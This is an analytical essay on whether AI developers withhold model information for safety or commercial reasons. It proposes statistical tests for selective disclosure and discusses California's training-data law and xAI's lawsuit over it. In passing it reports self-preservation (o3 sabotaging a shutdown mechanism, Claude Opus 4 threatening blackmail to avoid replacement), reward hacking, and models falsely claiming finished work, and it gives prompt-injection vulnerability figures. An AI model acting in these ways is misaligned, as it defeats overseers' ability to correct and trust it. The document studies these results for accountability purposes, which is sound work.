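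The safety reason fits the withheld items less well. Sutskever's remarks suggest that OpenAI might have published more in 2023 if safety had been its only reason, though he never said so. Competition alone would have been reason enough to withhold everything on the list. Because OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, safety helped justify secrecy about items such as chip counts, where it had little force. Readers who wouldn't accept lost profits as an excuse for withholding information about a risky product might accept public safety. The report is therefore weak evidence of pretext, but stronger evidence that OpenAI used the safety reason to support the competitive one.

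The dataset is a harder case, because OpenAI may have had a third, unstated reason to withhold it, the risk of copyright lawsuits. Language models learn from huge amounts of text copied from the web, some of it under copyright. Zingg and colleagues point out that publishing a dataset lets anyone search it for protected works, which makes lawsuits easier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists copyright exposure among the reasons companies may withhold details of their models.

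Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one reason for withholding the training data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't answer when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material, but this proves little, since a cautious lawyer would tell any company not to answer. Fear of lawsuits would explain hiding the names of the sources but not the total size of the dataset, and OpenAI hid both. It might have done so for competitive reasons alone, or for competitive and legal reasons together. A company afraid of lawsuits also has a motive to hide that fear, because plaintiffs could use an admission against it.

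### What outsiders worked out

Outsiders soon estimated some of the missing figures, partly from what OpenAI had published. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, used the loss chart and existing scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. At the size these implied, an ordinary model would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training data, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper considered it more realistic that GPT-4 was a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data.

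Outsiders could also infer from the product's speed that the model was sparse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calculated that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips couldn't run an ordinary (dense) model with 1 trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second for a single user. OpenAI was serving a larger model at human reading speed on older chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists models that it believes took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, with a confidence level for each. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at about 1.6 × 10²⁵, labels the figure "low-precision", and describes the model as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. The methods behind these estimates can be badly wrong, but competitors could make the same estimates, so they would probably have learned little more from a rounded figure from OpenAI. The competitive reason for secrecy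 was strongest for the exact data mix and the unpublished techniques, which are harder to infer from outside.

It is hard to say whether the estimates did any harm. No well-known case of misuse traces back to a figure for GPT-4's size or compute, as one would expect if attackers have little use for such figures. Rivals reached GPT-4's scale, but a company that can afford a training run of that size probably learns more from its own experiments than from an outside estimate. The figure has also lost most of its commercial value. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) combined Epoch's estimates of GPT-4's compute with estimates of data center capacity to show how much easier a run of that size had become.

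### The same items in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on the wrong side of history in how open it was about its technology (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). This almost reversed Sutskever's earlier statement to The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to be open in the first place. But the company's documentation of its main models has become more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes a decline in some kinds of disclosure, from a long research paper for GPT-3 to a mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages for the GPT-5 models.

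Outsiders still have to estimate GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI argues that the final training run used less than GPT-4.5's, partly because OpenAI was still learning how to scale up the later stages of training. Rivals could have learned of this change of strategy from an official figure, so OpenAI may have had a better competitive reason to withhold GPT-5's compute than GPT-4's.

OpenAI's closest rivals are about as secretive. As of October 2026, Zingg and colleagues class the GPT-5 models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4 as fully closed, meaning that their developers do not publish the weights, data or training pipeline. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 have downloadable weights, which reveal their architecture and size, but their developers do not publish the data or pipeline.

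Developers generally document compute worst. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models at 97% for architecture and basic properties, 48% for training and data, and 11.5% for compute and energy. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Attackers have little use for these figures, so safety is a poor explanation for the gap. Commercial secrecy is a better one, though some developers may never have measured their energy use.

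A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models and the Swiss project behind Apertus, publish nearly everything about their models. Nvidia does the same for Nemotron 3, except for some training data that it has no right to redistribute. That reason covers only the data Nvidia withholds. But Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and gains when other companies train large models, so its openness doesn't show that OpenAI could have published as much without a greater commercial loss.

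## Are favorable results published and unfavorable ones withheld?

The GPT-4 report included some poor results, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI published a fair sample because they don't know what else it measured. A system card with twenty good results and two bad ones might contain every result the developer has, or the developer might have withheld forty more bad ones.

In the matched-list test, an outsider lists every result the developer is known to have for a model, published or not, and compares how often the developer published the favorable and unfavorable ones. Leaving aside results that would help an attacker, the two rates should be similar if embarrassment plays no part in the developer's decisions.

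### Building the list

The test has four steps:

1. List the results that the developer has, using its safety framework, its earlier system cards and the work of outside evaluators.
2. Write a rule for what counts as favorable, and apply it to each result before checking whether the developer published it.
3. Search for each result in everything the developer has published, and ask the developer about any that seem to be missing.
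4. Compare the share of favorable results that it published with the share of unfavorable ones.

A safety framework helps outsiders identify which test results should exist because it commits the developer to certain tests. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, notes that Google DeepMind's updated framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, so outsiders can expect results on each of these for new models. Earlier system cards also show which tests a developer already knows how to run, and it probably ran them again on the next model.

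Outside evaluators are the most useful source because they report test results. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) cites a finding by Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. This result can be listed as unfavorable whether or not OpenAI mentions it.

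A framework or an old system card usually reveals only that a test probably took place, so an outsider can't classify the result as favorable or unfavorable. Inferring from the developer's silence that the result was unfavorable would assume what the comparison is meant to find out. The best option is to mark the result as unknown and run the comparison twice, counting unknown results as favorable the first time and unfavorable the second.

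Many results are ambiguous, so it matters that they are coded as favorable or unfavorable before anyone checks whether they were published. A high score on a hacking test might alarm a regulator but attract a customer who sells security software. Someone who already knows that the developer withheld the score will be tempted to call it unfavorable. Ideally, one person codes the results and another checks whether they were published. People disagree even with written criteria. Wan and colleagues report that two researchers independently scored each of 1,300 items for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and differed on 138.

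Outsiders can also easily miss results that a developer did publish. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for six companies. On average, the agent found more than the human team on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and less on 8. When they sent draft scores to all 13 companies for comment, the average score rose by nearly 10 points out of 100. An outsider who doesn't ask the developer will probably count some published results as withheld.

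### A worked example

Suppose an outsider lists 18 results for a model and finds the following.

| | Published | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Unfavorable | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The developer published 90% of its favorable results and 38% of its unfavorable ones. With so few results, this could be chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

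The developer could have chosen 12 of the 18 results in 18,564 ways. Of these, 560 include exactly 9 favorable results (10 ways to leave out one favorable result, times 56 ways to pick 3 of the 8 unfavorable ones). Another 28 include all 10 favorable results. So the probability of choosing at least 9 favorable results by chance is 588 ÷ 18,564, or about 0.03. This is the one-sided p-value, which counts only selections skewed toward favorable results.

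A p-value of 0.03 means that a developer that ignored how its results came out would produce such a split about 3% of the time. It doesn't mean that the chance of an innocent explanation is 3%. The outsider still needs a prior and a likelihood ratio to estimate the probability of pretext, and honest developers may produce the same pattern for reasons other than luck. Someone who tests nine companies and treats any p-value under 0.05 as suspicious also has up to a 37% chance of flagging at least one company that did nothing unusual.

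The result is fragile too, as the table shows.

| What the outsider got wrong | Favorable published | Unfavorable published | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 0.03 |
| The developer never ran one of the "withheld" unfavorable tests | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.06 |
| One withheld result was really favorable | 9 of 11 | 3 of 7 | 0.12 |
| One decision covered four of the withheld unfavorable results, so they count as one | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.24 |
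| Two withheld results were really favorable | 9 of 12 | 3 of 6 | 0.29 |

The problem in the fourth row is probably the most common. Fisher's test assumes that each result was disclosed or withheld separately, but a developer that removes a whole appendix on biological risk has made one decision, however many results the appendix contained.

The list may be biased in either direction. Whistleblowers, journalists and outside evaluators look for failures, and hardly anyone leaks that a secret test went well. The list will therefore contain too few withheld good results, which makes the developer look worse than it is. But a developer that hides its bad results well keeps them off the list, which makes it look better than it is. An outsider usually can't tell which bias is larger.

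### What happened when a regulator had the full list

Drug trials are the best model for this test because the regulator has a complete list of them. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must also say in advance how it will measure and analyze the outcome, and submit the raw data afterward. It can't drop a failed trial or change what the trial was measuring without the FDA knowing.

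Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants to list 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They classified each trial by whether the FDA, which had no stake in what journals printed, had judged it positive. They then searched the medical literature for an article on each trial and, if they found none, contacted the manufacturer, finally by certified letter with a deadline for reply.

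| FDA's judgment | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

In the published articles, 94% of the trials appeared successful, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. Selective publication also inflated the drugs' average effect by about a third, from 0.31 in the FDA's data to 0.41 in the journals (on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). Each drug still beat the placebo when the researchers combined its trials. An AI developer that publishes selectively may likewise make a moderately good model look better than it is.

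The study also shows why an outsider has to read what the developer published, not just check that it was published. Of the 36 trials that weren't positive, 14 (39%) appeared in print, but 11 of those 14 articles presented the trial as a success. Two of the 11 put a secondary result ahead of the outcome that the company had promised to measure, and nine left that outcome out. Only 3 of the 36 trials (8%) were published with results that matched the FDA's assessment. A larger study of 105 trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, found that 25 of 52 negative or questionable trials appeared in print. Ten of those were reported as positive, and five more had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked, so only 10 of the 52 were published without either problem.

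A company can also hide a bad trial by averaging it with better ones. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 32 of the 74 antidepressant trials had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in papers that combined several trials. Those papers gave individual results on the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo, for only 22% of the trials that had appeared nowhere else. An outsider should therefore code a result as withheld if the developer reported it only as part of an average, such as a single refusal rate for all dangerous requests.

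Even with the complete list, Turner and colleagues couldn't tell why the unfavorable trials went unpublished. The companies might not have submitted them, or the journals might have rejected them. The second explanation hardly applies to AI developers, which publish their own system cards. Another defense is that the trials were too flawed to publish. The researchers replied that well-funded companies had run them to international guidelines, and owed the patients who took part a convincing public reason for not publishing. An AI developer could also claim that a test was too flawed to publish, and sometimes it would be right. But people tend to look harder for mistakes in a test when they dislike the result, so a developer may, in good faith, discard more unfavorable results than favorable ones.

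Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 (47%) of the other 15. For the older drugs, the researchers' revised count showed that companies had accurately published 11% of the trials that weren't positive. The US had meanwhile made companies register their trials publicly and report basic results. The researchers think this probably helped, though they also mention lawsuits and bad publicity as possible causes. Enforcement of the rules was weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

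Most of the remaining gap came from one drug, vilazodone, whose two positive trials appeared in journals while its five negative ones did not. By Fisher's test, that split has a 1 in 21 probability (about 0.05) of happening by chance. The test can rarely be used on a single product, and it could be used here only because the FDA had all seven trials. Two of the other new drugs had no hidden or altered trials. So little could be inferred about any particular company from the industry average, and the same caution applies to AI developers.

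The researchers also suggest that later studies concentrate on negative trials. Companies publish nearly all the positive ones, so those contribute almost no information. Studies of AI developers should likewise put most of their work into finding unfavorable results, because benchmark scores that a developer would have published anyway add little information.

### What AI developers report about capabilities and risks

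Nobody outside an AI developer appears to have a list like the FDA's, so the evidence on AI mostly compares types of disclosure across companies. In the most systematic example, the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

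Twelve of the 13 developers tested their models' capabilities before release and published the results at release. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, did the same for risks. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to capability results helping to sell a model, while risk results could bring lawsuits.

Twelve companies reported capabilities and four reported risks, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. All four that reported risks also reported capabilities, eight reported only capabilities, and none reported only risks. If each of those eight had been equally likely to report only capabilities or only risks, the chance of all eight reporting only capabilities would have been 1 in 256.

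The 12 to 4 comparison is still far from a matched list. A company fails the risk indicator if it never tested for risks, if it tested and kept the results to itself, or if it published them weeks after release. Only the second case is selective disclosure. Risk results can also be favorable, because many risk evaluations conclude that the model is safe enough. The comparison is therefore good evidence that companies prefer to publish results that help them sell their products, but weak evidence that any of them is withholding unfavorable results.

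The companies most criticized for secrecy don't all fit the pattern either. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied 60% of the index's indicators on risks and 25% of those on capabilities. Alibaba satisfied 0% on risks and 50% on capabilities, and Meta and DeepSeek each satisfied 20% and 50%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the two groups of indicators differ in difficulty. For example, no company got the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with its tests. But it would be wrong to infer from the industry total that Anthropic or OpenAI neglects risk reporting.

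The index's figures on safeguards come closer to a like-for-like comparison. Eight companies described the safeguards they had built into their models, and three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well these worked. Publishing a safeguard's failure rate may make a company look worse than just describing the safeguard. But the other five may never have tested theirs, which would be worrying for a different reason, because they would be advertising safeguards without knowing whether they work.

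In the more recent *AI Safety Index*, which uses evidence up to June 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D−. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The companies that share the most also got the best grades for risk assessment. This might be because careful companies have less to hide, or because reviewers can only give credit for tests they can see.

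The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A low grade from the institute is therefore weak evidence of pretext, because an F for risk assessment may mean that the company has many unpublished results or that it has none.

The institute also sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. xAI was among those that didn't, for the first time since the index began. Two questions covered each outside evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. These ties matter for the matched-list test because an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to publish what it found, and its silence would then look like an absence of bad results.

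### Publishing the best of many attempts

Selective disclosure can also happen within a single favorable result. Developers compete on public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. Wan and colleagues warn that these rankings are often flawed, citing 2025 work by Singh and others. A ranking can mislead, for example, if a developer privately enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

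Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each measured score is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, and with 20 versions the average error rises to nearly 19 points. A developer that publishes this score is honestly reporting a real measurement, but the score would probably fall if someone tested that version again.

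To detect that a developer published only its highest-scoring version, an outsider using the matched-list test must know how many versions the developer entered. Otherwise, the list will contain only the one favorable result that the developer published. The test also needs a fixed standard for "favorable", such as beating the leading rival. If "favorable" means "the highest score", the developer will by definition have published all of its favorable results and none of the others, whatever its motives.

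A developer could reasonably keep the failed versions private because they might reveal what it was working on, but that is a weak reason to withhold how many there were.

### Leaving out results that would help an attacker

The biggest problem with the test is that some results are both embarrassing and dangerous, so honest caution can produce the same pattern the test is meant to detect.

The remedy is to run the test only on results that wouldn't help an attacker. In the worked example, suppose four of the five withheld unfavorable results describe dangerous capabilities. With those four excluded, the developer published 9 of 10 favorable results and 3 of 4 unfavorable ones, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.51, so the apparent evidence of pretext disappears. If only one of the five is dangerous, the comparison is 9 of 10 against 3 of 7, with a p-value of 0.06, and the pattern is still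 worth asking about.

Suitable results include:

- how often the model invents facts or claims to have finished work that it hasn't done
- how often it games a test to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking
- ordinary benchmarks on which it did worse than rivals or its own predecessor
- bad behavior in invented scenarios
- evaluations that failed to run or had faulty methods

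The list should contain the result but not the method. Even a bare failure rate may help an attacker choose a target, though. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable of the models, at 94.3%. That figure is useful to attackers, but people deciding whether to build a product on the model also need it to protect themselves. The outsider should decide which results are dangerous while coding them, before checking whether they were published. Otherwise, it becomes easy to excuse a favorite company or condemn a disliked one.

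Leaving out the dangerous results shortens the list, so the test is less likely to find anything. It also means the test doesn't cover biological weapons or hacking, where secrecy matters most. In those areas, somebody has to read the withheld text.

The test is more useful when the developer cites trade secrets, because rivals have little use for the kinds of results listed above.

Published results that are both sensitive and flattering can also be useful evidence. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues point out that these include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers think this level of detail poses little or no security risk, so the disclosure was sensible. But if a developer publishes its defenses and then cites security to withhold,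 say, how often its model invents facts, it is applying that reason unevenly.

### The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 system card

In May 2025, Anthropic published an unflattering result about its new model, Claude Opus 4. The system card described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and read in company emails that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement.

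Journalists wrote headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Goldman reports a further backlash over another test, in which the model contacted the authorities about people using it for unethical purposes. Some critics said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, had told her before the launch that the company wanted to pressure all the labs to become safer.

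On a matched list, the blackmail result is unfavorable, of little use to an attacker, and published, which is the kind of evidence that counts most in a developer's favor. Anthropic could still be withholding worse results, especially since it markets itself as safety-minded and so gains some commercial benefit from candor about an alarming test.

One such disclosure can change the outcome of the test. If the developer in the worked example had published 4 of its 8 unfavorable results instead of 3, the p-value would be 0.09, which most people wouldn't consider suspicious. A developer that knew outsiders were counting could publish one or two embarrassing but unimportant results and withhold the serious ones. Counting can't catch this, so the outsider should also ask whether the withheld results matter more than the published ones. The blackmail result, by contrast, was important, and it visibly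 hurt Anthropic in the press.

The reaction gave other companies a reason to disclose less, and Goldman thought they probably would. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out. Both companies drew criticism for the missing or late documents, but neither faced reports that its model was a blackmailer, though the documents didn't show how either model would have behaved in the same test.

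So the public punished the company that ran the test and published the result, whether or not its model was worse than the others. A company in that position can protect itself by withholding the next bad result, or more effectively by not running the test, which leaves nothing for a whistleblower to leak. A developer that discloses selectively at least has to find out what its model does. If outsiders treat every published failure as a scandal, developers may run fewer tests as well as disclose fewer results.

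Some scoring schemes give companies a reason to publish unfavorable results. The Transparency Index awards a point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the result is good or bad. But a point on an academic index probably matters less to a company than a week of hostile headlines.

Independent testing has a better chance of changing the incentive to withhold unfavorable results. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs the tracker that iAfrica describes, which measures competing models in the same way on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what they report. Once figures like these are public, a developer gains little by withholding its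 own. Outsiders can also look in each company's system cards for the good and bad results that someone else has already measured. The matched-list test usually lacks such a set of results.

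## Has the same information been disclosed in another document?

Information that a developer leaves out of its safety report may be available from outside testers like Gray Swan, or in the developer's own launch posts, investor filings, conference talks or forms required by regulators. In the cross-document test, an outsider searches the developer's other disclosures and rivals' publications for the missing item. If it is already public, publishing it again should do little extra harm, and the stated reason for withholding it is weak.

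The test works best on trade secret claims, because information that the whole industry knows isn't a trade secret, however it got out. An information hazard claim can remain valid after more disclosure, because facts that are harmless while scattered across ten documents may help an attacker once someone collects them. A developer can also do harm by confirming information that is already public. If a blogger describes a way past a safety filter, attackers have to spend time finding out whether it works, and a system card that confirmed it would save them that time.

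### What counts as the same information

Similar passages on the same subject can disclose different information. US freedom-of-information law has a strict test, the official-acknowledgment rule, for whether information has already been disclosed. Federal agencies may refuse to release some kinds of information, such as classified material, but a requester can overcome the refusal by showing that the agency has already made the information public. The earlier disclosure must be official, match the information requested, and be as specific as that information.

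A general statement in one document doesn't disclose the details withheld in another. In 2023, OpenAI refused to disclose how much data GPT-4 was trained on. Its later *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the company developed its systems on datasets containing "trillions of tokens". A rival who reads that statement still can't tell whether GPT-4 was trained on 2 trillion tokens or 20 trillion.

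The two disclosures must be about the same thing, because a fact about one system or quantity may reveal little about another. OpenAI's statement covers its systems in general, so even an exact number wouldn't establish GPT-4's data size. Compute figures are especially easy to mix up, because a developer might announce the compute used for its final training run but withhold the total, which includes failed runs and experiments.

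Official confirmation matters because it removes doubt. A competitor planning an expensive training run would rather have OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4's size than an outsider's estimate.

Waiver of privilege can force a party to open up related material, but official acknowledgment reaches only the information that is already out.

An outsider judging an AI developer doesn't always need an official disclosure. A reliable leak or a rival's paper may be enough to show that information is no longer secret. To judge pretext, though, the outsider needs the developer's own disclosure, because only that can show that the developer doesn't treat the information as secret.

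### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer declines in its system card to report how often attackers get past its model's safeguards, because it says the figure would help them. Its public product page advertises that the safeguards stop 99.1% of attempts, which implies a failure rate of 0.9%. That may or may not be the withheld figure, depending on the details.

| What is already public | As specific? | Same thing? | Official? | Result |
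|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stops 99.1% of attempts", from the same model and test | Yes | Yes | Yes | The secret is out |
| "Industry-leading protection" | No | Can't tell | Yes | Nothing useful is out |
| "Stops 99.1% of attempts", from the previous model | Yes | No | Yes | The new model's rate is still secret |
| A blogger's estimate that about 1% of attempts succeed | Nearly | Yes | No | Attackers have a rough figure, but the developer hasn't released one |

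A complete match, as in the top row, would show that the safety reason didn't justify withholding that figure. The match would be weaker evidence of pretext, because a company has no reason to be embarrassed by a number it uses in its advertising. More likely, the people who wrote the system card didn't know about the product page.

A near match can be more suspicious than an exact one. Suppose the developer published the 99.1% figure from an easy test and withheld the figure from a hard one, on which the safeguards stopped only 70% of attempts. If failure rates help attackers, the developer should have withheld both, but it withheld only the bad one. The developer could still be honest, since attackers would think a model with a 30% failure rate was worth their time but would go elsewhere if the rate were 0.9%.

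Suppose, for illustration, that a complete match occurs in 10% of pretextual claims and 5% of genuine ones, and this kind of near match in 40% of pretextual claims and 10% of genuine ones. If the prior probability of pretext is 20%, a complete match would raise it to 33% and the near match would raise it to 50%. The near match is therefore stronger evidence of a pretextual motive, even though the complete match does more to refute the claim.

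### California's training data law and xAI's lawsuit

*X.AI v. Bonta*, a lawsuit over training data, gives the test some real documents to work on. It concerns a California law, AB 2013, that took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that are available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the 12 topics in the summary, which include:

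- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- how the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected the data, and when it first used it

The legislature didn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs. It also didn't exempt trade secrets, whereas SB 53, California's law on safety reporting by the largest developers, does.

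xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on December 29, 2025. The company argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that the secret xAI claimed was its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them.

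A day after suing, xAI posted a short disclosure under the same law and said it revealed no trade secrets. It put this in its safety framework, where it also reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property (xAI, 2025). The company argued that full compliance would require more detail than it had posted, and that it needed to protect that extra detail.

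### Why the judge refused an injunction

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry. He first ruled that xAI could sue even though it had already posted something, partly because California wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against the company.

xAI lost on trade secrets because it described the industry more than itself. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal objected to its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and argued that the differences between the datasets matter to competition. But it never alleged that it had a dataset nobody else used, that its datasets were meaningfully larger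 or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

Federal courts in California require a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from what people in the field already know. Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026*, Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), but he couldn't tell whether xAI's were. Outsiders who look for the same information in another document have the same difficulty, because they can't check whether a secret is already public until someone explains what it is. Courts often let companies file such details under seal, so xAI could probably have explained its claimed secrets to the court without making them public.

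The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, which gets less protection, because the required disclosures help people choose between AI products. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use facts about training data. But the state hadn't yet shown that it needed to require so much disclosure, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

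He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, which undercut its argument that the word is too vague for developers to understand.

The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal found only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for a preliminary injunction, not that the law is constitutional. xAI can still gather evidence and argue its trade secret claims in more detail.

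### What the rivals posted

By mid-January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries under the law that xAI said would destroy its trade secrets. OpenAI's is five short paragraphs. Anthropic's is longer and goes through the topics one by one, but neither summary names any datasets.

xAI has since described its training data in more detail. In August, under its new name, SpacexAI, it published *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a form that the EU requires for general-purpose AI models. The table compares it with the rivals' California summaries. The Anthropic column relies on Goodwin's account and on passages quoted in Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*.

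| Topic | OpenAI (California) | Anthropic (California) | SpacexAI (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Much the same, plus its use of a general web crawler | Much the same, naming posts on X and anonymized data from the coding tool Cursor |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
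| Copyright | Some data may be protected | Some data may be protected | Has licenses from rightsholders for some text and images |
| Collection dates | From about 2018 | Refers readers to its system cards | Web crawl from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| First use | 2021 | Not given | Not given |

The rivals' summaries are good evidence against the broadest version of xAI's claim. Two close competitors, with as much reason to protect their data, decided they could publish this much. All three companies use the same general kinds of data, so a list of those kinds can't be a secret of any one of them. Anthropic also lists nearly the same sources on a public help page, *How do you use personal data in model training?* Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret. For example, a company with a clever way of filtering its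 data can disclose that it filters the data without explaining how.

But a rival's disclosure fails the matching condition, because it concerns the rival's data. OpenAI's summary doesn't reveal what is in Grok's training set, and xAI might have an unusual source that even a general description would expose. Rivals can also have less to lose from disclosure. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens (Willison, 2026), a far more exact figure than any in the table. It also let anyone download the model, so the architecture and size were public anyway.

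The bigger gap is that the rivals may not have complied with the law. Johnston argues that Anthropic fell short of it on several topics, and that OpenAI's and xAI's summaries are similarly vague. If California decided that "sources or owners" means the names of actual datasets, all three would have to reveal much more. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the state told the court in February that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets. But the state wouldn't rule out action against xAI, so the company's fear of a stricter reading was reasonable. The rivals' summaries show only that publishing a vague summary is harmless, which xAI had more or less conceded by posting one itself.

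### What the company's own EU form gives away

SpacexAI's EU form meets more of the conditions. It is an official document that the company published about its own models. On the amount of data, it is about as specific as California's law requires, since the law allows general ranges. It also matches, at least for the models it covers, Grok 4.5 and 4.6. The company would struggle to argue that the rough amount of text used to train those models is a trade secret.

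The form gives much less detail about the rest. xAI answered the question about large public datasets by describing material "from publicly available sources from the Internet", and named only X among the websites it crawled most. Maynard, a blogger who compared several of these forms, points out that the size bands are too broad to show how much data xAI used relative to other developers. "More than 10 trillion tokens" could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The figures are also self-reported and unaudited.

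The form is poor evidence that xAI's lawsuit was a pretext. The version for Grok 4.6 came out more than seven months after the company sued, and a firm may honestly try to protect information that a regulator elsewhere later makes it publish. The EU required the form, so publishing it doesn't show that the company thought the information was harmless. Voluntary disclosure in a launch post would be stronger evidence.

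A group of nonprofits and scholars made a similar argument to the appeals court in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They argued that developers already publish this kind of information in model cards (another name for system cards), citing xAI's card for Grok 4.1 and cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The argument would be strong if the cards covered the same topics in the same detail, but in that passage they cited the cards as a whole without matching them to the 12 topics, and two documents about training data can have very little in common.

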